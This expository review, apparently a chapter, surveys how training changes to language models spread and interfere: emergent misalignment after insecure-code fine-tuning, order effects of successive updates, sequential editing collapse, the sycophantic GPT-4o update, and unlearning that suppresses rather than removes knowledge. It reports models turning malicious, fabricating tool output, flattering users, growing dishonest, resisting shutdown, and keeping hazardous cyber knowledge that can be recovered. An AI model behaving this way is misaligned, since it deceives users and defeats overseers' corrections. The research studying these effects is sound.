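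A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a faulty answer, TURF picks out the feature most responsible for the fault and retrieves the 1,000 most similar response features from the training data. It then finds which prompt features occur most often alongside them. Tulu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate vocabulary, and TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 matches to formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

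Such associations can also distort test scores. In one of Tulu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting code, compared with 0.07 per cent in its other mathematics data. Many of that dataset's responses use a Python tool that the deployed model does not have. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tulu 3 tried to use the tool 50 per cent more often. It made up the tool's output, which was often wrong, and its accuracy fell. RL on mathematics problems had not removed this behaviour.

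The strongest evidence comes from retraining. In about 250 of Tulu 3's training examples, the model rejects a false claim about an invention, such as the premise of "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or added examples in which the model accepts a true claim, these wrong denials became less common. Every version still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims, as intended.

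The 250 examples belonged to a block of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that block also lowered the rate of false denials. An engineer who inspected only the examples about inventions would therefore have missed part of the cause.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In these cases the unwanted behaviour resembles something in the training data. Emergent misalignment is more surprising, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious on unrelated subjects.

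Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered by accident that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models began to praise the Nazis and suggest electrocution as a cure for boredom. They gave clearly malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

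*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped narrow down the cause. One contained secure code. The other contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Training on flawed code caused broad misalignment mainly when the user in the examples had not asked for the flaws.

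The leading explanation comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by using RL to reward wrong answers. They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many features. Of the 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

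The most influential feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues concluded that pre-training teaches a model many personas, some of them malicious. Strengthening such a persona lowers the loss by making the bad code or advice more probable, but it also makes the persona's other behaviour more probable.

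This fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing mechanisms, but it doesn't explain why models don't learn only to write bad code. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that such a narrow solution exists, but models learned it only when the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. The broad solution was more stable and more efficient.

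In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account and argue that misalignment spreads by ordinary generalisation from the training data. For 822 real chatbot prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to receive answers that were more malicious. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Models that the team had only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern consistently.

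Li and colleagues also found that the misbehaviour did not always depend on the same internal direction. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48 per cent. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

These results count against the idea of a single evil persona that fine-tuning switches on everywhere. They count less against Wang and colleagues' findings, because different datasets activated different mixtures of their ten features, and insecure code produced the most distinctive mixture. Several overlapping features, whose activity depends on both the training data and the prompt, would explain most of the evidence on both sides.

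### When misalignment appears and how easily it reverses

How much bad data it takes to cause misalignment depends on the content of that data. With the dataset fixed at 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, while for code it took 75 per cent. The effect also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports applying the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly from one point to another.

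Rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a rate can change substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that a single overall rate does not show which behaviours changed.

Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps, or about 120 examples. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found, however, that almost immediate recovery in its experiments depended largely on a difference in the length of the training responses. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

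Dubiński and colleagues showed that some apparent recoveries were incomplete. They fine-tuned two models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt to format answers as Python code, as in the insecure training data.

| Model | Misaligned answers to standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 20% insecure code | With the coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
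|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations after training on the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was near zero on the standard questions and 0.41 per cent with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. After training on recipes of which 20 per cent were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

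The equations at the start of this section help explain the pattern. Harmless examples correct the model's behaviour on prompts like their own, but constrain it less on prompts that resemble the bad data, where the old behaviour can survive. Training on a better model's full output probabilities may give a stronger correction than training on example responses. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that this method brought misalignment close to zero even when the training text consisted of the unsafe examples that had caused the misalignment.

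### Generalisation is also the purpose of training

Fine-tuning depends on changes in behaviour spreading beyond the training examples, so one could object that nobody should want to stop the spread. The travel insurer fine-tuned its assistant on 5,000 conversations so that it would handle the next 50,000, and training that affected only the first 5,000 would be useless. Because its effects also spread, training on correct health advice repaired a fault caused by training on insecure code. Li and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as a normal case of generalisation.

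Maintenance is difficult because developers choose the training examples but can't control how broadly the model generalises from them. Even well-intended training can have bad side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding that training on a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic.

Data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after deployment, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest but somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that it reads. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the removal is the likely reason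 for the weaker resistance. If so, the same training had increased both dishonesty and resistance to prompt injections.

### How well developers can predict the spread

Developers can now make useful predictions once they know which behaviour to measure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. They converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. On this scale, the rates for a given pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

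z(other subject) ≈ α + β × z(trained subject).

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If 50 per cent of answers on the trained subject are unsafe, the formula predicts 31 per cent on the other subject. If 84 per cent are unsafe, it predicts 54 per cent.

Different models mostly shared the same line for a given pair of subjects, so the researchers could fit it on four models and use it to predict the fifth. The median R² (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. Accuracy varied between models and subjects. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights.

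Changing the usual settings (the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights) mostly moved a model along the same line, so weaker spread came with weaker learning of the intended behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of less spread at the same training loss. Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe answers, but not for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers the team trained.

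The distance measure of Li and colleagues can make forecasts before fine-tuning because it needs only the original model and the training data. Its correlation of −0.73 is weaker evidence about any single prompt, because the team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. Adding a random token to the end of a prompt could change the answers considerably, and distance did not reliably predict those changes. Another method, from *From Data to Behavior* (2026), correctly predicted that fine-tuning would give a model a hidden preference for pandas, but it predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent when the actual rate was 63.4 per cent.

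All of these methods work only if somebody already suspects the behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI would have thought to measure how often a model mentioned goblins, and no standard release test covered sycophancy when GPT-4o became sycophantic. To study unexpected side effects, Ye and colleagues used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets, each of which gave a model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

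The team showed machine-learning researchers a sample of 64 datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

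The effects of these datasets are harder to predict than those of ordinary training data, because the search favoured effects that were difficult to foresee. Many of the effects are also modest. They depend largely on the data, as 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. But some datasets did not produce their side effect again when the team repeated the fine-tuning, so inspecting the data cannot always show what a particular training run will do.

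## Do successive modifications interfere with one another?

Successive modifications can interfere badly with one another, but the amount varies widely between pairs. Some pairs produce almost the same model in either order, while in others the wrong order undoes much of one change. The side effects described so far mostly came from a single round of training. A deployed model has usually gone through several rounds, each starting from weights that the earlier ones changed.

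### Why the order matters

Suppose developers take one gradient step on objective A and then one on objective B. Let θ be the starting weights, η the learning rate, and g_A and g_B the two gradients at θ. The first step moves the weights to θ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient of B is no longer g_B but approximately

g_B − ηH_B g_A.

Here H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B, which gives the rate at which each entry of B's gradient changes with each weight. In the terminology of *The Order Is The Message* (2026), g_B is the content term, because it depends only on B's data and the current weights, and −ηH_B g_A is the entanglement term, because it arises only when a step on A has come first. After both steps the weights are approximately θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A. In the opposite order the last term is η²H_A g_B and the rest is the same, so the two end points differ by about

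η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Mathematicians call the part in parentheses a Lie bracket.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let A = ½(x + y − 1)² and B = ½(x − 2)², and start at (0, 0) with η = 0.5. If the step on A comes first, the gradient is (−1, −1) and the weights move to (0.5, 0.5), where A is zero. The gradient of B there is (−1.5, 0), so the second step moves the weights to (1.25, 0.5). If the step on B comes first, the gradient is (−2, 0) and the weights move to (1, 0). Since x + y is now 1, A is zero and the step on A changes nothing.

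| Steps taken | End point | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, then B | (1.25, 0.5) | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| B, then A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the same gap. H_B g_A is (−1, 0) and H_A g_B is (−2, −2), so the bracket is (1, 2), and multiplying it by η² gives (0.25, 0.5). The match is exact because the second derivatives of these two losses are constant.

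Each objective ends with a lower loss when its step comes last. When A came first, the step on B raised the loss on A from 0 to 0.281. Both losses are zero at (2, −1), so the objectives are compatible, and the weights would approach that point if the steps kept alternating. If A were ½(y − 1)² instead, the two objectives would depend on different weights, so the bracket would be zero and both orders would end at (1, 0.5).

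### From two steps to a training run

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) checked the formula on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. They trained a LoRA adapter in each model on a mixture of five tasks, then took one step on each of two tasks in both orders. When they used the same examples for prediction and measurement, the median ratio of the measured gap to the predicted gap was 1.002.

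They also calculated how large a step must be before the gap reaches a tenth of the two steps' combined movement. In the example above, that step size is about 0.14. In the real models, it varied by a factor of about a thousand across combinations of model and task pair. For more than a third of these combinations, order began to matter at step sizes where the effect of each update alone was still easy to predict. A team can therefore misjudge the combined effect of two updates even when it knows the effect of each.

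It is less clear whether the bracket can forecast anything useful. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used it to predict which order of training on two datasets would give a lower loss on a third. For instruction-tuning data, the prediction was right 98.1 per cent of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1 per cent after 20, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy after 20 steps was only 57.1 per cent with AdamW, a common optimiser for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so gradients from the first dataset also affect the steps on the second, and the formula leaves this effect out.

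In a stricter test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket from one set of examples, made the updates with another and measured the effects on a third. The bracket failed to predict those effects. So far, the formula explains order effects better than it forecasts the result of a long training run.

The most familiar order effect in maintenance is forgetting, in which training on B damages what the model learned from A. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders. The rise in A's loss during training on B correlated with the gap between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this is nearly true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends close to its best performance on A.

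Kwapong's more practical result is for teams that no longer have the old data. When training on A finished, he stored a small summary consisting of the weights, the gradient and the 20 directions in which the loss curved most. He then used this summary and B's data to estimate the bracket during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on B. Where the network had learned A well and was forgetting it slowly, the estimates ranked training runs by their eventual forgetting with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for a standard penalty that measures how far important weights have moved.

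The estimate was useless when the network had only half learned A, and the penalty was as good or better for fast forgetting. None of these networks had more than about 270,000 weights, so it's an open question whether the method would work for a language model.

### Editing, unlearning and compression

Gradient steps are only one kind of modification. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B, which is now several generations old. They applied each pair in both orders and scored the results with two measures of composability.

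Suppose an edit's success score is s₁ when it comes before compression and s₂ when it comes after, where 1 is perfect. Order sensitivity is the absolute difference between s₁ and s₂. Order-free error is 1 minus the higher score, which is the error that remains in the better order. The researchers' verbal definition of order-free error uses a maximum, but their printed formula uses a minimum.

The reported results are consistent only with calculating order-free error from the maximum of the two scores, one for each order. Combining MEMIT, a method that edits many facts at once, with Wanda, a pruning method that here set a quarter of the weights to zero, gave an order-free error of .05 and an order sensitivity of .24. If the error is calculated from the maximum, the two scores are .95 and .71. If it is calculated from the minimum, they are .95 and 1.19, which is impossible because a score cannot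 exceed 1.

On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the order sensitivity of the same pair was .00. A team that relied on MMLU would have found the two orders equally good, although one of them reduced the edits' success by about a quarter.

The best order depends on the compression method. Compressing before editing was generally better for pruning and for the quantisation method AWQ, while editing first was better for GPTQ, the other quantisation method tested. The comparison is slightly uneven because most compressed models have to be decompressed before editing. In the "compression first" tests, the researchers therefore compressed the models, edited them and compressed them again.

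The travel insurer's engineers edited their assistant, made it unlearn some records, and then quantised it. How well the edit survived unlearning would depend greatly on the unlearning method. Gradient difference trains a model to do worse on the unwanted material while keeping its predictions on other data. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations on inputs about the unwanted subject. The scores below are derived from the two measures that Kolbeinsson and colleagues reported.

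| Unlearning method | Editing method | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Fine-tuning | .99 | .32 |
| Gradient difference | MEMIT | .93 | .53 |
| Gradient difference | LoRA | 1.00 | .44 |
| RMU | Fine-tuning | 1.00 | .99 |
| RMU | MEMIT | .97 | .96 |
| RMU | LoRA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RMU's own effect survived too. In the better order, the models answered 28 or 29 per cent of questions about the unwanted subject correctly, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and reversing the order changed this by at most 4 points. (Whether such a model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it is a separate matter.)

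The edits in these tests concerned general facts, and the unlearning concerned biological and cyber weapons. The researchers suggest that this difference in subject may be one reason the two combined so well. The insurer's edit and unlearning would both involve insurance claims, so the insurer could not count on the same result.

### The order of post-training stages

Recent work has found similar effects in the main stages of post-training. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied SFT, RL with automatically checked answers, and on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. The main experiments used a student with 4 billion weights and a teacher with 14 billion, and measured average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics and science.

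The student started at 18.9 per cent. Distillation alone raised it to a peak of 33.6 per cent, after which it fell to 29.2. A short round of SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation raised the peak to 35.4 per cent and prevented the later decline. RL before distillation raised the student to 38.5 per cent, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4.

Throughout this decline, distillation kept moving the student's output probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the distillation loss did not reveal the problem. The teacher scored only 42.1 per cent, so a student that had learned a different way of solving the problems may have had little to learn from it. When the team first improved the teacher with RL and gave the student a short round of SFT, the student reached 43.8 per cent after distillation.

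The training method used before RL also affected accuracy after it. The team prepared some students with SFT and others with distillation, and the two groups began RL with similar accuracy. After 260 steps of RL, the SFT group had reached 33.4 to 36.8 per cent and the distillation group 38.5 to 43.1 per cent. A test just before RL would not have shown this difference, or would even have favoured SFT, because the SFT students were then slightly ahead on average.

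A model's value preferences, like its accuracy, depend on the path. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training data from survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of examples that matched each group's answer. If 70 per cent of the examples match the Democrats' answer and the trained model gives that answer 85 per cent of the time, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

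The team compared five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), SFT followed by RL, and SFT followed by both in either order. On questions where the parties differed, RL followed by DPO amplified the imbalance in Llama 3.1 8B by 17.3 points, while DPO followed by RL amplified it by 0.2 points. Across three models and three pairs of groups, finishing with RL amplified the imbalance less in eight of nine cases.

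Order is only part of the explanation, because the team used unbalanced data in the last stage and balanced data in the earlier ones. Swapping DPO and RL therefore also changed which method used the unbalanced data. A cleaner comparison is between runs that end with RL, with and without an extra stage of balanced DPO before it. The extra stage reduced amplification for all three pairs of groups in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, but increased it for all three in Qwen3 8B.

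The researchers suggest that the reduction occurs because DPO makes a model confident. When the model writes eight answers to one question, most of them agree and earn similar scores, so RL has little to learn from.

A model's history also affected how it responded to further changes. The team compared models that leaned Republican after the last of three stages. Some had also leaned Republican after the first stage, while others had leaned Democratic. Fine-tuning both groups on the same 40 examples with Democratic answers reversed 25 per cent of the Republican answers in the models that had first leaned Republican and 62 per cent in those that had first leaned Democratic.

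### Thousands of edits to the same weights

The insurer edited one fact, but a company keeping a model up to date might edit thousands. Methods such as MEMIT treat a weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is a list of activations that represents the subject of a fact, and its value Wk is the output that later layers use to work out the answer. An edit changes W to give the key a new value, with a penalty for changing the values of other keys.

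Edits interfere when their keys overlap. Suppose W has two weights, both 0, and produces a single number. The first edit should make the key (1, 0) give 1, and the smallest change that does this is W = (1, 0). The second edit should make the key (1, 1) give 0. That key now gives 1, and the smallest correction leads to W = (0.5, −0.5). The first key then gives 0.5, so the second edit has undone half of the first. Solving for both edits together gives W = (1, −1), which satisfies them exactly.

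With real models, the damage can build up unnoticed before it becomes severe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general language ability held up in the early rounds, so an engineer who stopped testing at 1,000 edits would have had little warning of the collapse. Both deteriorated rapidly after round 10 and had collapsed almost completely by round 20.

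The team traced the collapse to a small part of each edited matrix. A matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. When the researchers kept only the strongest components, which made up 5 per cent of the total strength, the model retained about 63 per cent of its performance on language tests. Random changes of a fixed size did the most harm when they affected these components. By round 20, the edits had rotated the strongest directions nearly at right angles to the original ones.

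Those observations alone would not establish the cause, but the researchers also intervened by removing from each edit the part that would have disturbed the strongest components. With this protection, MEMIT still had a success score of 83.45 per cent after 10,000 edits on ZsRE, a standard set of test questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, addressed the problem of overlapping keys. Their method keeps a running summary of all previous keys, so that each new edit produces the same matrix as solving for all the edits together. They proved that the worst-case limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows with the logarithm of that number for methods that try to protect them, and stays constant for the new method.

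Ordinary sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, had both failed on Llama 3 8B by 2,000 edits. The table gives the new method's results, in per cent, on Qwen3 8B with CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts.

| Edits so far | Edit works as worded | Edit works when rephrased | Unrelated answers unchanged | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
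| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

Collapse is therefore avoidable, at least up to 10,000 edits, but the edits were still imprecise. About half of them failed when the researchers rephrased the question, and the score for unrelated answers was already very low after 1,000 edits. On ZsRE that score was higher, at about 38 per cent, and hardly changed as edits accumulated. MMLU scores again barely reflected the problem.

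The guarantee is also limited to edits to one layer, or to several layers that the method treats independently. Many editing methods change several layers in turn, and a change to an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones.

Other methods try to keep edits apart. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts in a separate memory, and its edits remained effective through 5,000 updates. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts. After 20,000 edits with this method, Llama 3 8B still gave the updated answers to sample questions, while models edited with competing methods often produced garbled text or lost their edits, especially the earlier ones.

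### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

Changes made at the same time can also interfere with one another, as OpenAI suspects happened in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with candidate improvements involving memory and fresher training data.

OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal. The ratings probably made matters worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company had also seen the memory feature increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

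Modifications can cause such a failure simply because their effects add up. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. If either signal is added alone, the honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher overall and training continues to favour honesty, but if both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher and training favours flattery. Tests of each signal alone would have found nothing wrong, even though neither signal changes the other's effect.

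The combined model did well in a trial with users before its release, but this was weak evidence. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on that measure.

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for it. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable measurements over the testers' sense that something was off, and later described this as "the wrong call".

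After the release, staff watched early usage and users' reactions for two days before it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The rollback took about a day because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI afterwards promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned a trial phase that users could join to give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

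This is the best-known case of several changes apparently combining to cause a fault, but the evidence that they combined is weaker than in the controlled experiments because OpenAI published no results for models trained with only some of the changes. In the later goblin case, staff mainly suspected one reward signal.

### How many combinations need testing?

Ten modifications can be applied in 3,628,800 different orders. If building and testing a model for one order took an hour, testing them all would take about 414 years. Testing each of the 45 pairs in both orders would take 90 hours, which is feasible but can miss faults that appear only when three changes are combined. In the reward example, for instance, if the honest answer had led by 0.5 points, adding any two of the new signals would have left it ahead, but adding three would have reversed the result.

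Pairwise interactions may nevertheless capture much of the effect of order. Sweeney scored the six possible orders of three datasets using only the brackets for each pair, and picked the best order in 87.5 per cent of 200 trials. For 56 school and university subjects, a similar method found an order that beat at least 99 per cent of 500 random ones, and the computation needed for the scores grew only in proportion to the number of subjects. All the orders in this second test, chosen or random, used only one training step per subject, which is far from a full post-training run.

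Some combinations may need little testing because they are nearly independent. RMU barely disturbed any of the three editing methods, and MEMIT combined almost as well with AWQ, with edit success of .93 in the better order and .92 in the worse. Similar results in both orders do not establish independence, however, because both can be equally bad. Combining MEMIT and Wanda, for example, gave a score of about .03 in either order for leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

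A pair of modifications that works well in one model may not work well in another. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated their tests on two other models, the order of editing and unlearning still made little difference, but the results for editing and compression varied from model to model.

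## Do patches remove a fault or hide it?

Many patches hide a fault without removing it, and teams often can't tell the difference with their usual tests. The evidence is strongest for unlearning, where most methods that researchers have examined closely seem to leave the unwanted knowledge in the weights. Hidden faults matter more in a model that will be modified again, because a later change can bring them back.

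### Removal, suppression and displacement

The travel insurer's engineers made their assistant unlearn a former customer's records. They now ask it for her claim number, and it doesn't give the right one. Perhaps the weights no longer hold the number, and the engineers have removed the fault. Perhaps the weights still hold it and a later step in the network keeps it out of the answer, which is suppression. Or the fault may have moved somewhere the engineers haven't checked, which is displacement. For example, the assistant might refuse the direct question but still print the number when it drafts a letter to her.

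The easiest way to check is to ask the model the same question in other ways, which requires no access to its weights. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that unlearning can work for one form of a question while the knowledge remains available through another form with the same meaning. In November 2026 Microsoft Research published a controlled study of this problem, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but when the researchers changed the questions and prompted the model strategically, they recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

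Retraining is a stricter test. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed fine-tuning an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asking it about other facts of the same kind that cannot be guessed from the first set. Suppose a model answered 80 per cent of the second set correctly before unlearning and 30 per cent afterwards. If the weights no longer hold those facts, retraining on the first set cannot supply them, and the score should stay near 30 per cent. According to 凤凰网, accuracy in their experiments returned to 88 per cent of its original level, which would be about 70 per cent in this example. The experiments used models and methods from 2024, but the test is still useful because it distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it again.

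Researchers can also look inside the network. If its middle layers favour the right answer but its last layers suppress it, the network still contains the knowledge.

In all three kinds of test, one positive result is enough to rule out removal, but no number of negative results can confirm it, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions, retrained too little or looked in the wrong layer. The best comparison would be with a model that had never trained on the data.

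### How unlearning works

That comparison also formally defines success. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the chosen data. Exact unlearning guarantees this. One such approach, SISA, divides the training data into parts and keeps intermediate copies of the weights, so developers need to retrain only from the point where the unwanted data came in. According to the survey, this takes far too much computation for large language models.

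Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference. Training involves chance, so retraining without the data could produce many different sets of weights. For every group S of possible models, the definition requires

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no probability can differ by more than a factor of about 1.105. Checking this directly would take many retrained copies, and avoiding retraining was the reason for using unlearning in the first place. Most methods for language models therefore come without such a guarantee, and developers judge them by their test scores.

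Gradient-based methods use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make a text less probable. The loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, which is 0.7 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million. This loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep damaging the model long after the text has become improbable. Gradient difference, one of the methods in the composability experiments, adds ordinary training on other data to limit the damage.

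Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the steps shrink as they succeed. It compares the text's current probability with its probability under a fixed copy of the original model. If r is the ratio of the two, each gradient step is multiplied by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ),

where β is a setting. With β equal to 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable. This prevents runaway damage, but the loss still depends only on what the model outputs. It is as low for a model that knows the text and withholds it as for one that has lost it.

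Representation-based methods such as RMU work on the activations instead. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model to minimise

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖².

Here x is text about the unwanted subject, y is other text, h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same activation in the original model, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes activations on the unwanted subject towards a meaningless target, so the later layers get no useful input. The second term keeps activations on other text close to the original model's. Neither term depends on whether the facts are still stored in the weights.

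A third approach borrows from model editing. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed *ZeroUnlearn* because retraining takes a lot of compute and aggressive fine-tuning tends to degrade related knowledge. They calculate a weight change that maps a sensitive input to a neutral target and removes the input's original representation. They report better results than existing methods, with little loss of general ability.

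### What neurons revealed about unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap's neuron study contains the most detailed recent test of whether these methods remove anything. Their second case study used public copies of open-weight models that other researchers had put through unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions.

In the usual version of the test, the model picks a letter from A to D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. The two versions can give completely different results. If unlearning makes all four answers a hundred times less probable, the model will hardly ever write the correct answer, but will still rank it above the other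 three.

凤凰网 reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would rank it first on a quarter of those questions.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways that the methods hid the knowledge. With the methods that did best on the usual test, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. A loss like RMU's encourages this solution, since the model can satisfy it by detecting the subject and scrambling the activations.

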